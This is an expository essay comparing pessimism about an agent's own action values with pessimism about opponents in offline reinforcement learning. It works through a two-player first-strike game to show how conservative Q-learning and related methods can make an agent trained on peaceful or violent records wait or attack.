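# Pessimism about one's own gains and pessimism about other agents' intentions: which one conservative learning methods instill, and what it does to conflict

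## Two ways to be pessimistic when choosing between attack and waiting

In decision theory and machine learning, pessimism means acting on estimates that are deliberately worse than one's best guess. Engineers build it into programs that have to learn from old records and can't try actions themselves. Economists use the term to describe people who don't trust any single set of odds. An agent choosing between attacking and waiting can be pessimistic about what its own actions will earn, which usually makes attacking less attractive. It can also assume the worst about what others will do, which may make striking first look prudent. Both attitudes are called caution, but they can push the same agent in opposite directions.

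### Rewards, policies and action values

An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a person, a government or a program. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, which gives either a fixed action or a set of probabilities over actions for each situation. After acting, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was for that agent. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its policy based on past rewards to collect as much reward as possible over time.

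*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) extends these terms to several agents. Each agent's reward then depends on what all of them do together, which makes the situation a game. A best response is the action that earns an agent the most, given what the others are doing. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays Rock, but it may not be once the opponent starts to vary.

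Most of what follows turns on the action value, or Q-value: the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, gives the standard definition, which in slightly simplified notation reads

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, the r's are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen. In a game that ends after one move, the sum has one term, so the action value is the expected payoff.

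An agent with finite data overestimates the value of some actions and underestimates others, so the action that looks best is often one it has overestimated. In Q-learning, a basic method for learning action values, such an overestimate can also spread to the estimates for earlier situations.

The effect can occur even when the estimates themselves are unbiased, as *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed for decisions in general. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simple case, in which three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Games can make the problem worse because the number of action combinations multiplies with the number of agents, so the maximum is taken over more estimates. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on the resulting error that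 grows with the square root of the number of agents, for the case where every combination is equally good.

A program that can act in the world can correct its overestimate of an action by trying the action and recording what it earns. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed record of past behavior, with no new trials, so it cannot correct overestimates this way. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) identify this as a central difficulty in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and they address it by deliberately learning low values.

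### Where pessimism can enter a game

In a game, an action has no definite value until one says what the others will do. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this explicit. If the situation stays fixed and o stands for the other side's action, their expression comes down to

Q(a) = sum over all o of P(o) × Q(a, o)

P(o) is the probability that the other side does o, and Q(a, o) is what the agent gets when it does a and the other side does o. The others need not be enemies. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) uses the same average for teammates and takes the probabilities from a learned model of their actions.

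An agent can therefore be pessimistic by lowering its estimate of Q(a) or by shifting the probabilities P(o) toward the behavior from other agents that would be worst for it.

Own-value pessimism means deliberately underestimating what one's own actions will earn, usually especially for actions with little data. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the general method as subtracting a penalty from the ordinary estimate, with a large penalty where there is little data.

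Opponent pessimism means giving extra weight to the actions by others that would hurt the agent most or, at the extreme, assuming that others will take them. Guarino and Ziegler (2021), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Strategic Interactions under Ignorance*, study the extreme form, where players assign no probabilities to the others' actions and only have a list of the ones they think possible. For each action of her own, a pessimistic player assumes that the others will pick the listed actions that are worst for her. She then chooses the action whose worst result is the least bad, a rule known as maxmin. If her list doesn't include an attack, her pessimism won't lead her to expect one.

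An agent can also do without an explicit model of the others. He et al. point out that if the opponents' policy never changes, the agent can treat them as part of the environment and use ordinary Q-learning. The action values then already reflect how often the opponents attack, along with everything else that affects the outcome. Own-value pessimism lowers these combined values. Opponent pessimism has no separate attack probability to adjust, although a worst-case assumption about the whole environment would have much the same effect, since the environment now includes the opponents.

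Most algorithms represent other agents' conduct rather than their intentions, so opponent pessimism is usually pessimism about what those agents will do. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe programs that count an opponent's past moves. If the opponent has played Rock three times and Scissors once, the program predicts Rock next with 75% probability. They treat recognizing an agent's objectives as a separate task. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys a wider range of models, including some that sort opponents into classes such as "aggressive" and some that infer goals and plans.

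One exception is the program in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), which infers another agent's goal by finding the goal under which its own policy would best reproduce that agent's moves. But a program that only counts attacks cannot record whether they came from greed or from fear, and the difference matters a great deal when both sides would rather have peace.

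### The first-strike game

Suppose two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to Wait or to Strike. One player's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are symmetric.

| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | −10 |
| **Strike** | 8 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the other agent strikes. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p, and striking is worth 8(1 − p) + 0p, or 8 − 8p. Waiting is better when 10 − 20p > 8 − 8p, which means p < 1/6. The two actions tie at p = 1/6.

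Both players like mutual waiting best, so neither gains by attacking a side that was going to wait. Mutual waiting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to Wait while the other strikes falls from 0 to −10. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 essay on international relations, Jervis illustrates this kind of situation with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters will all eat well if they trap the stag together, but each has to rely on the rest.

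Peace can break down through preemption, in which one side attacks because it expects the other to attack otherwise. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this could happen to rational players as each one's fear increased the other's. In the first-strike game, a player with no wish to attack may suspect that the other side doubts this. If that doubt is above one in six, the other side has reason to strike, which gives the player a reason to strike first.

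The payoffs determine how much fear it takes to make attacking the better choice. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* lists the conditions that favor cooperation, including a small loss from being the victim and a small gain from exploiting others. If waiting while the other strikes had a payoff of −2 instead of −10, waiting would be the better choice up to p = 1/2 instead of 1/6. If a surprise attack had a payoff of 9 instead of 8, the limit would drop from 1/6 to 1/11.

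### Three changes to the agent's estimates

When p = 0.25, Wait is worth 5 and Strike is worth 6, so an agent that doesn't adjust these estimates will strike. The penalty in conservative Q-learning can lower the estimate for Strike by 2, to 4. If Wait stays at 5, the agent will then wait, though it still expects the other side to attack one time in four.

At p = 0.1, Wait is worth 8 and Strike 7.2, so the agent waits. Extreme opponent pessimism raises p to 1. Wait is then worth −10 and Strike 0, so the agent strikes.

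If an agent puts a weight w on the worst case and the rest on its own estimate, it acts as if p were 0.1 + 0.9w, which exceeds 1/6 once w is above roughly 0.074. So even a weight of 8 percent on the worst case makes the agent attack an opponent that, by its own best estimate, would have left it alone nine times out of ten.

Assuming the worst about an opponent is more natural in some games than in others. Albrecht and Stone recall that early chess programs planned against a worst-case, infallible opponent. This describes a strong chess player fairly accurately, because whatever hurts one side helps the other. In the first-strike game, a player who strikes a waiting opponent gives up 2 points (getting 8 instead of 10) to lower the opponent's payoff by 20. Someone might do this out of fear, but is unlikely to do it for gain. Worst-case beliefs push players toward attack in games like this one,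 but the same beliefs calm players down in some other games.

In the last change, p stays at 0.1 and the agent returns to own-value pessimism, but the markdown of 2 now applies to Wait. Wait drops from 8 to 6 and Strike stays at 7.2, so the agent strikes. A markdown of the same size produced peace at p = 0.25.

Own-value pessimism therefore makes attack less likely only if it penalizes attacking more than waiting, which its definition doesn't guarantee. The penalty is larger for actions with less data. Attacks are rare in a record of mostly quiet years, so the penalty falls mainly on attacking, but a record from a long war may contain so few examples of restraint that it falls mainly on waiting.

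A single formula covers all of these cases. Let m be the markdown on Strike minus the markdown on Wait. The agent waits as long as

p ≤ (2 + m) / 12

With no markdown the limit is 1/6. A markdown of 2 on Strike raises it to 1/3, which is why the agent at p = 0.25 held back. A markdown of 2 on Wait lowers it to 0, so the agent strikes if there is any chance of attack. Equal markdowns on both actions cancel out and leave the agent's behavior unchanged. The formula also shows roughly how much pessimism about the agent's own gains is needed to offset pessimism about the other agent's intentions. If the latter raises the agent's estimate to p = 1, it will wait only if Strike's markdown is at least 10 points larger than Wait's.

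Opponent pessimism is also a markdown in effect. Moving p from 0.1 to 1 takes 18 points off Wait and 7.2 off Strike, so the agent behaves exactly as if it had marked down both actions, Wait more heavily. This is why the two kinds of pessimism are easy to confuse. They differ in what determines the size of the loss. With own-value pessimism, it usually depends on how often an action appears in the data. With opponent pessimism, it depends on how much the other side's conduct can hurt the agent after each action, and in this game waiting leaves the agent much more exposed.

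### Risk aversion and accurate bad news

Risk aversion can produce the same behavior without either kind of pessimism. Rawat notes that an agent that maximizes expected reward is indifferent between a certain 100 and a coin flip that pays 0 or 200. A risk-averse agent takes the certain 100, even if it believes the coin is fair.

At p = 0.1, Wait yields either 10 or −10, and Strike yields either 8 or 0. Suppose the agent judges each action by its average payoff over the worst fifth of outcomes, a form of the common risk measure conditional value at risk. For Wait, half of that worst fifth is −10 and the other half is 10, which averages to 0. For Strike, half is 0 and half is 8, which averages to 4. The agent therefore strikes, even though its estimate of p is correct and it has not lowered any of the payoffs.

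A risk-neutral agent that took p to be 0.5 would arrive at the same two numbers, 0 and 4. Rawat describes several results of this kind, in which a worst-case model of the environment and a risk-sensitive objective are the same mathematical problem. Guarino and Ziegler likewise find that the predictions for their pessimistic players match those for infinitely risk-averse players. To tell which attitude an agent has, one may therefore need to look at its estimates as well as its behavior. The risk-averse agent still puts the chance of an attack at 0.1, while the opponent pessimist acts on a higher figure.

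A low estimate isn't pessimistic if it is right. Suppose the true value of Strike is 6, but an agent's raw estimate is 8 because selection favors chance overestimates. Subtracting 2 corrects the error, but it would be pessimistic if the raw estimate were already 6.

Some methods can leave the final values too high or too low, depending on a setting. In *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), that setting is the number of separate value estimates the program maintains. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) varies a different setting to find the point where the error is close to zero. Own-value pessimism deliberately goes past that point. It can be hard to tell how far past, because nobody knows the true values outside test problems.

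Likewise, setting p at 0.9 does not indicate opponent pessimism if the other side attacks nine times out of ten.

So whenever a pessimistic agent can either attack or wait, we need to ask what it is pessimistic about and whether that makes it more likely to attack or to wait.

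## Conservative Q-learning trained on a record of past encounters

Conservative Q-learning penalizes actions that are rare in its data. It can therefore restrain an agent trained on records of a long peace, where attacks are rare. With the same settings but records of a long war, it can make the agent attack an opponent who would have left it alone.

### The ordinary loss and the added term

Each entry in the record contains a situation, the action someone took there, the reward that followed and the next situation. The behavior policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced these entries. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) toward a target, which is the recorded reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next situation. Training minimizes the loss, which is the average squared gap between estimate and target.

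The program values the next situation using its estimate for the action its current policy would choose there. If nobody in the record took that action, no recorded reward corrects the estimate, and an overestimate enters the targets for earlier situations.

Kumar and colleagues keep this loss and add one term to it:

α × (average Q over actions drawn from μ − average Q over recorded actions)

Here μ is a distribution over actions that roughly follows the agent's current policy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimizes the total, which lowers the values of actions the policy favors and raises the values of actions in the record. These two effects largely cancel for an action that is both favored by the policy and common in the record.

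A simpler version has only the downward push. With a large enough α, it underestimates the value of every action, but by more than necessary. On one set of recordings from a simulated one-legged robot, it underestimated the value of its policy by about 151, compared with about 43 for the version with both pushes.

The effect on each action has an exact formula in the tabular case, where the program stores a separate number for every situation and action. Take a single situation. Let b(a) be the share of recorded choices there that were action a, and let T(a) be the average target for that action. The part of the loss that depends on Q(a) is then

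½ b(a) (Q(a) − T(a))² + α (μ(a) − b(a)) Q(a)

The minimum is where the slope is zero, which gives

Q(a) = T(a) − α (μ(a)/b(a) − 1)

The factor ½ comes from Kumar and colleagues' loss, and without it the penalty would be half as large. An action loses value if μ gives it more probability than the record does, and gains value if μ gives it less. In a game with several moves, these changes accumulate because each target includes later values that the penalty has already changed.

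### A peaceful record and a violent one

The first-strike game has one move, so T(a) is the average payoff of action a in the record. Let α be 0.5 and let μ be uniform over the two actions.

Suppose 10 percent of the recorded choices were strikes. The estimated value of Strike then falls by 0.5 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 2. The same expression for Wait is 0.5 × (0.5/0.9 − 1) ≈ −0.22, so its estimated value rises by 0.22. Strike therefore loses 2.22 relative to Wait, which raises the highest attack probability at which the agent still waits from 1/6 to about 0.35.

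Now suppose 10 percent of the recorded choices were waits. The estimated value of Wait falls by 2 and that of Strike rises by 0.22. Against an opponent that never attacks, Wait drops from 10 to 8 and Strike rises from 8 to 8.22, so the agent strikes and gives up 2 points in every encounter.

Records between these extremes have milder effects. The limit on p is about 0.22 if a quarter of the recorded choices were strikes, stays at 1/6 if half were, and drops to about 0.11 if three quarters were. With these settings, the agent begins to attack harmless opponents once strikes make up roughly 89 percent of the record.

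The uniform μ makes the arithmetic easy, but the most common version of the algorithm weights each action in proportion to the exponential of its current estimate. This softens the penalty, because an action is penalized less once its estimate has dropped. With the peaceful record and p = 0.25, Wait is still ahead, but by about 0.5 instead of 1.2. With the violent record and p = 0, Strike is still ahead, but by less than 0.1.

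The strength of the effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every payoff in the game were ten times as large, an α of 0.5 would still change these values by 2 points, which would hardly matter.

### What the lower-bound theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues concerns the value of a policy, meaning the average of its action values weighted by how often it takes each action. If μ equals the policy π under evaluation, the learned value of that policy is no higher than its true value. For a single decision the shortfall is

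α × sum over all a of (π(a) − b(a))² / b(a)

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the policy copies the record exactly. With finite data the estimates also contain chance errors, so the bound holds only with high probability, and only if α is large enough to outweigh those errors. A longer record requires a smaller α.

The theorem allows some learned action values to exceed the true ones. In the peaceful record with p = 0.25, the true value of Wait is 5 and the learned value is 5.22, so an agent that always waits would expect slightly more than it will get. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because μ was uniform while the policy was not. If μ also put all its weight on Wait, Wait would lose about 0.06 and the bound would hold.

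But Strike would then gain 0.5, because μ would give it no weight, and at p = 0.25 the agent would switch to striking. So μ has to keep following the policy as training changes it. For the full algorithm, Kumar and colleagues prove the bound assuming that the policy changes slowly.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also shows that the method amounts to maximizing the return estimated from the data, minus a penalty for departing from the behavior policy. It then derives a guarantee, known as safe policy improvement, that with high probability the learned policy is not worse than the behavior policy by more than a certain margin. After a long war, the behavior policy is the one that fought it, so an agent that keeps fighting can satisfy the guarantee.

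*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, explains that pessimistic methods in general can compete with any policy that has good coverage, meaning that the data include enough of the situations and actions the policy would lead to. Without pessimism, guarantees of this kind require good coverage of every policy the learner might consider. A record of violent encounters covers restraint poorly, so the guarantee gives little assurance that the agent will do as well as a policy of waiting.

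Even good coverage of the best policy may not be enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem in which the learner knows that the true value function is one of four candidates. If the two best actions are close in value, the data it needs can still grow with the square root of the number of situations. The learner can know the values fairly well and still be unable to tell which policy is safe to use. The paper also gives the first analysis of how much data conservative Q-learning needs outside the tabular case.

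All of these results also assume that the agent will act in the environment that produced the record. In the first-strike game, the other player is part of that environment. If the other player starts to attack more often after the recording ends, the true value of waiting drops and may fall below the estimate that was meant to be its lower bound.

### How the other side's attacks enter

Conservative Q-learning has no separate estimate of what an opponent will do, so the other side's attacks affect it only through the average payoffs. If the other side struck in 30 percent of the recorded encounters, Wait earned 4 on average and Strike earned 5.6. The algorithm never replaces the 30 percent with a higher figure, so it adds no pessimism about the opponent.

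The agent's own recorded choices and the other side's attacks therefore affect its decision separately. The following table varies both while keeping α at 0.5 and μ uniform.

| Own recorded choices | Other side's attacks | Wait: average → learned | Strike: average → learned | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% strikes | 5% | 9 → 9.22 | 7.6 → 5.6 | Waits | Waits |
| 10% strikes | 30% | 4 → 4.22 | 5.6 → 3.6 | Strikes | Waits |
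| 90% strikes | 5% | 9 → 7 | 7.6 → 7.82 | Waits | Strikes |
| 90% strikes | 30% | 4 → 2 | 5.6 → 5.82 | Strikes | Strikes |

The penalty changes the decision in two of the four cases. An agent with a patient record keeps waiting even though its neighbor attacks fairly often, and an agent with an aggressive record attacks a mostly peaceful neighbor. Neither agent has misjudged its neighbor. The averages can also outweigh the penalty. If the neighbor attacked with probability 0.40, even the agent with the patient record would strike, because its limit is 0.35.

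In a real war both sides attack a lot, so both effects would usually push the agent toward attacking. Someone who saw only the agent's behavior might conclude that it had learned to expect attacks from its opponent, even though the behavior was partly due to having hardly any data on restraint.

The averages may also be misleading for a reason unrelated to pessimism. Suppose both sides acted on warnings that the record leaves out, so that the other side struck in half of the encounters where the agent struck and in 5 percent of those where it waited. The record then gives an average of 9 for Wait and 4 for Strike. But at a moment of warning, when p is 0.5, Wait is worth 0 and Strike 4. An agent that learned from these averages would therefore wait at moments of warning, when waiting is the worse choice.

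### Agents trained on the wrong rewards

If the record matters this much, an agent might behave much the same even when its rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by replacing the rewards in standard sets of recordings with zeros, random values, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, mostly to control simulated robots.

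Many of the agents trained on wrong rewards still did well. In the hopper task, where a one-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling over, they often performed much better than the behavior policy, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright longer, although the wrong rewards did not encourage this.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to two causes that work together. The first is that pessimism gives an agent a long-term incentive to stay within its data, by avoiding actions that lead to unfamiliar situations later. They call this a survival instinct. The second is that the recordings are often biased in a helpful way. A recording stops when the hopper falls, so the long recordings come from robots that stayed up, and an agent that tries to stay within the data has to stay up too.

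Without that bias the effect mostly disappears. On the simulated cheetah, which can't fall and whose recordings all have the same length, agents with wrong rewards did at best about as well as agents that imitated the data. Results were also weaker with recordings from a mixture of policies, because agents could stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. Conservative Q-learning was one of the less robust methods. On a two-legged walking task it failed almost completely with wrong rewards, except on recordings from an expert.

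The first-strike game shows how this could happen in a conflict. If the sign of every payoff is reversed, then at p = 0.1 Wait is worth −8 and Strike −7.2, so an agent without a penalty strikes. With the peaceful record, the penalty changes the values to −7.78 for Wait and −9.2 for Strike, so the agent makes the right choice and waits, but for a reason unrelated to the payoffs. The violent record makes the agent strike at p = 0.1 even with the correct payoffs. Li and colleagues warn more generally that if the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, training on the right reward may not produce the right behavior.

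They also tried to use the effect deliberately. They took a benchmark for safe control, deleted every step that had incurred a safety cost, and trained two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The agents mostly kept their safety costs low and did about as well as the best specialized methods, except on one group of tasks where other methods struggled too.

The equivalent for a conflict would be to delete all strikes from the record. Because b(a) is in the denominator of the formula, the penalty on Strike grows without limit as strikes disappear from the data, so long as μ still gives them some weight. An agent trained on that record would keep waiting even if the other side attacked half the time. It could also reach situations that no peaceful encounter had led to, where it would have no data to guide it.

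### Other methods that stay near the data

Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem of unrecorded actions by never estimating their values. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, estimate how good the best recorded actions in a situation are, using a squared error that weighs positive gaps more heavily than negative ones. The agent then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. In the tabular case the probability of each action is proportional to

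b(a) × exp(k × Q(a))

where k sets how much the values count compared with the record. With 10 percent strikes in the record and p = 0.25, Strike is worth 6 and Wait 5. If k is 1, the agent strikes 23 percent of the time, and if k is 3, it strikes 69 percent of the time. An action that never appears in the record gets no probability at all. Implicit Q-learning therefore favors recorded conduct too, although a large enough difference in value can outweigh the record.

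The method's treatment of chance also affects how it treats the other player. Kostrikov and colleagues considered applying the lopsided error to the whole target but rejected this because a high target might just reflect a lucky outcome. In the first-strike game, an extreme version of the rejected approach would value Wait at 10 and Strike at 8, the payoffs when the other side waits, so the agent would in effect assume that its opponent will wait. The final method instead averages over outcomes the agent doesn't control, so it is neither optimistic nor pessimistic about attacks by others.

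Policy constraints act directly on the agent's choices. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, adds a term for imitating the recorded actions to an existing algorithm. This favors recorded conduct but needn't make the agent's value estimates pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues tested a method of this type on recordings of an expert at the hopper task. Its estimates were higher for some random actions than for the recorded ones, and the gap widened during training until the policy got worse. Such an agent may hold back from attacking even while it estimates that attacking has a high value.

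Another approach trains two separate value estimators, or critics, and uses the smaller of their estimates. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, describes this rule and conservative Q-learning as two practical ways to build in pessimism. The rule penalizes actions on which the critics disagree. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) show in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* that taking the minimum is similar to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation among critics from their average. They estimate the multiple at about 0.6 with two critics, 1.6 with ten and 3 with 500. In their tests, random actions received a much larger penalty than actions like those in the record.

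Taking the smallest of several critics' estimates usually favors recorded conduct as well, but two critics are often too few. On one set of hopper recordings, Kumar and colleagues found that the smaller of two estimates was too high by about 26 trillion, and the smallest of twenty was too high by 885,000. Conservative Q-learning's estimate was too low by about 7. On the same recordings, An and colleagues needed 500 critics for stable learning, but only about a tenth as many after they found a way to make the critics more diverse.

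Disagreement among the critics triggers the penalty, and a rare action doesn't always produce disagreement. If the critics all happened to extrapolate to similar values for striking, an agent trained on a peaceful record could attack with almost no penalty. An and colleagues consider it an advantage that the rule doesn't penalize unrecorded actions whose values the critics can predict with confidence. This is probably right for a robot, but in a conflict it depends on whether the critics agree because their estimates are accurate, which can't be determined from a record without attacks.

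### When the conservatism is too strong or unnecessary

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied α in conservative Q-learning on a simulated task with two cubes. The agent took the fewest actions outside the usual range of the data at α = 2, but it succeeded most often at α = 10. Raising α further lowered the success rate without keeping the agent any closer to the data. Their explanation is that a very strong penalty lowers all value estimates and makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart. So raising α is not a dependable way to get more restraint, even when the record is peaceful.

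Lin and colleagues propose a method that needs no pessimistic values. One program learns only to imitate the data and generates several possible actions, and a separately trained critic picks the one with the highest estimated value. Across 30 tasks, this change raised the average success rate of a version of implicit Q-learning from 48 to 68 percent. Even an ordinary Q-learning critic worked well, because it only had to rank actions similar to recorded ones.

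In the first-strike game, this method would remove most of the agent's tendency to copy the record. At p = 0.25, striking has the higher average payoff. If an imitator trained on the peaceful record suggests ten actions, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is a strike, and the critic will then choose it. With fifty suggestions, the chance is over 99 percent. At p = 0.1, waiting has the higher average payoff, so the critic chooses Wait whenever an imitator trained on the violent record suggests it. The agent mostly does what the average payoffs favor, so it loses both the restraint it would have learned from a peaceful record and the aggression it would have learned from a violent one.

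Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, let the agent test unfamiliar actions after training. Their example is a choice between two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the data contain nothing about the other. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always plays the familiar machine, even if the other is far better. Without the penalty, it tries the unfamiliar machine for a while and then settles on whichever pays more.

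Ni and colleagues' full method was competitive with leading conservative methods on 33 sets of recordings and had the best average score on 7 of them. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 sets with low-quality behavior, but on only 3 of 15 with mediocre behavior and narrow coverage. When they added a penalty back, a small one made little difference on the main set of locomotion tasks, while the largest cut the average score from 80 to 57. A penalty could still help on individual tasks, and on one it nearly doubled the score. Conservatism seems least useful where the recorded behavior was poor and leaves a lot of room for improvement.

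Whether that carries over to conflict depends on the consequences of trying an action. An agent with a purely peaceful record that faced a long series of encounters might strike a few times to learn what it would gain by striking. Trying the slot machine doesn't change its later payouts, but a neighbor may respond to a trial attack by attacking for years. In a single encounter, the agent would gain nothing from experimenting, so it would go by its average estimate for striking, which could be almost anything if the record contains no strikes.

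Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that less pessimism is not always better. They study whether an agent can apply what it has learned to new but equivalent situations, such as a robot arm mounted at a different angle. They prove that it can do so perfectly with any amount of pessimism, if the pessimism is the same in equivalent situations and the best action is still rated clearly above the others. Mild pessimism that differs between equivalent situations can do much worse. In their tests with a two-jointed arm, inconsistent pessimism hurt performance more as it increased. With consistent pessimism, performance stayed close to the best possible even when the pessimism was ten times the highest return.

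Uneven data can make an agent's pessimism uneven. Suppose an agent has a peaceful history with one neighbor and a violent history with another, but both neighbors attack 10 percent of the time. Conservative Q-learning will make the agent wait when it faces the first and strike when it faces the second, even though the average payoffs are the same. Weltevrede and colleagues got the best results by training the policy to act alike in equivalent situations, but this requires knowing beforehand which situations are equivalent.

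## Offline learners that are cautious about their own actions and hopeful about partners

Conservative Q-learning does not adjust the other agents' recorded behavior, which can be a poor guide to how they will act if they are learning too. *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2021) presents a method for teams in which each agent stays close to its own recorded actions but assumes its partners will act better than they did in the data.

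The agents share a reward, but each learns alone from a record of its own actions and what happened next, without its partners' actions. Jiang and Lu give the example of autonomous vehicles that belong to different companies. If an agent did something sensible and its partner responded badly, the record shows only that the action led to a bad situation, so the agent underestimates the action's value. But the partners are also training to get more reward, so bad responses should become rarer.

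### Two changes to the recorded probabilities

In the record, each action led to each possible next situation with some frequency. The first change, value deviation, multiplies that frequency by

1 + (V(s′) − average V) / |average V|

V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation s′, assuming the agent takes its best action there. The average covers every situation that followed the same action. The program then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If all values are positive, the factor is V(s′) divided by the average, so a situation worth twice as much as another has a factor twice as large.

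The second change, transition normalization, divides each recorded frequency by itself, so every next situation recorded after an action counts equally, however rare. This is meant to get the agents to agree on how much a situation is worth, because agents with different records can value the same situation differently and end up pursuing different goals.

Neither change makes an agent less cautious about its own actions. In the main version, MABCQ, a model trained on the record generates actions similar to the recorded ones, and the agent adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Another version uses conservative Q-learning, which penalizes rare actions. In that version, α sets how cautious the agent is about its own actions, and a separate number ε, the optimism level, limits how far the value-deviation factor can move from 1. An engineer could set either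 number to zero without changing the other.

Jiang and Lu prove that learning with these altered probabilities converges, but only if all rewards are positive and γ is below r_min / (2r_max − r_min), where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards. Their experiments use γ = 0.99, which requires the lowest reward to be at least 99.5 percent of the highest. Adding a large enough constant to every reward always achieves this, but it also makes the values of all situations nearly equal in relative terms, so value deviation hardly changes the probabilities. The theorem therefore covers far-sighted agents only when they have very little optimism, and it probably doesn't explain the experimental results.

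### A game in which a little hope makes things worse

Jiang and Lu illustrate the problem with a game in which both agents receive the same payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1 | 5 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 6 | 1 |

In the data, agent 1 played A 80 percent of the time and agent 2 played A 40 percent of the time. Agent 1 therefore earned an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 from A and 3.0 from B. Agent 2 earned an average of 2.0 from A and 4.2 from B. So agent 1 chooses A, agent 2 chooses B, and they get 5 when they could have had 6.

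Value deviation changes agent 1's recorded probabilities for B from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2, because it gives the payoff of 6 six times as much extra weight as the payoff of 1. B is now worth 5.0 and A about 4.5, so agent 1 switches to B. Agent 2 also becomes more hopeful, but its partner played B so rarely that the value of A rises only to 4.0, compared with 4.81 for B. Agent 2 therefore stays with B, and the pair gets 1, the worst result in the game.

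| | Agent 1: A / B | Agent 2: A / B | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 3.4 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 4.2 | 5 |
| Value deviation only | 4.53 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 4.81 | 1 |
| Normalization only | 3.0 / 3.5 | 3.5 / 3.0 | 6 |
| Both | 4.33 / 5.29 | 5.29 / 4.33 | 6 |

The figures for the two steps together, calculated from the formulas, match those Jiang and Lu print. The row for normalization alone is a further calculation from the same formulas. It suggests that this game is weak evidence for the benefits of being hopeful about partners, since the agents reach 6 as soon as they ignore how often their partners took each action.

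### Results on robots and StarCraft

The robot experiments give hope a larger role. Several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot, and higher scores are better:

| | Neither change | Normalization only | Value deviation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| Walker | 28.8 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 54.4 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 19.8 | 34.1 | 43.1 |
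| Ant | 51.5 | 62.9 | 59.7 | 60.5 |

These are averages over five runs, and some of the runs differed a lot. The data also suited the method, because they contained many good actions with disappointing results. In 70 percent of each agent's record, either the agent was an expert and its partners were mediocre, or the reverse. When Jiang and Lu split standard robot recordings among several agents, the gains were mostly small and a few scores fell slightly. Ordinary decentralized learning was already close to a single controller on most of those recordings.

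In small battles from the video game StarCraft II, they added both changes to conservative Q-learning. With records of random play, the average reward in a battle with three marines on each side rose from 9.3 to 13.5. With records of expert play, it was about 19 with or without the changes, as one would expect if the partners had made few mistakes. But in a harder battle, again with records of random play, the reward fell from 6.7 to 5.7.

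### How partners' old mistakes lower an agent's estimates

Agent 1 in the matrix game starts with a low estimate of 3.0 for B because its partner in the data responded badly 60 percent of the time. The algorithm adds no pessimism about the partner, and the estimate is exactly right for the partner in the data. It becomes too low only when the partner improves. An agent trained on poor data can therefore expect too little from its partners, which looks the same as distrust from the outside.

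Learning from average recorded payoffs can also keep a war going. Suppose both sides in the first-strike game struck in half of the recorded encounters, independently of each other. Wait then earned 0 on average, and Strike earned 4. If both sides learn from these averages, both will strike, even though both prefer mutual waiting, which gives each side 10. The penalty in conservative Q-learning doesn't change this, because it favors neither action when the data contain equal numbers of waits and strikes.

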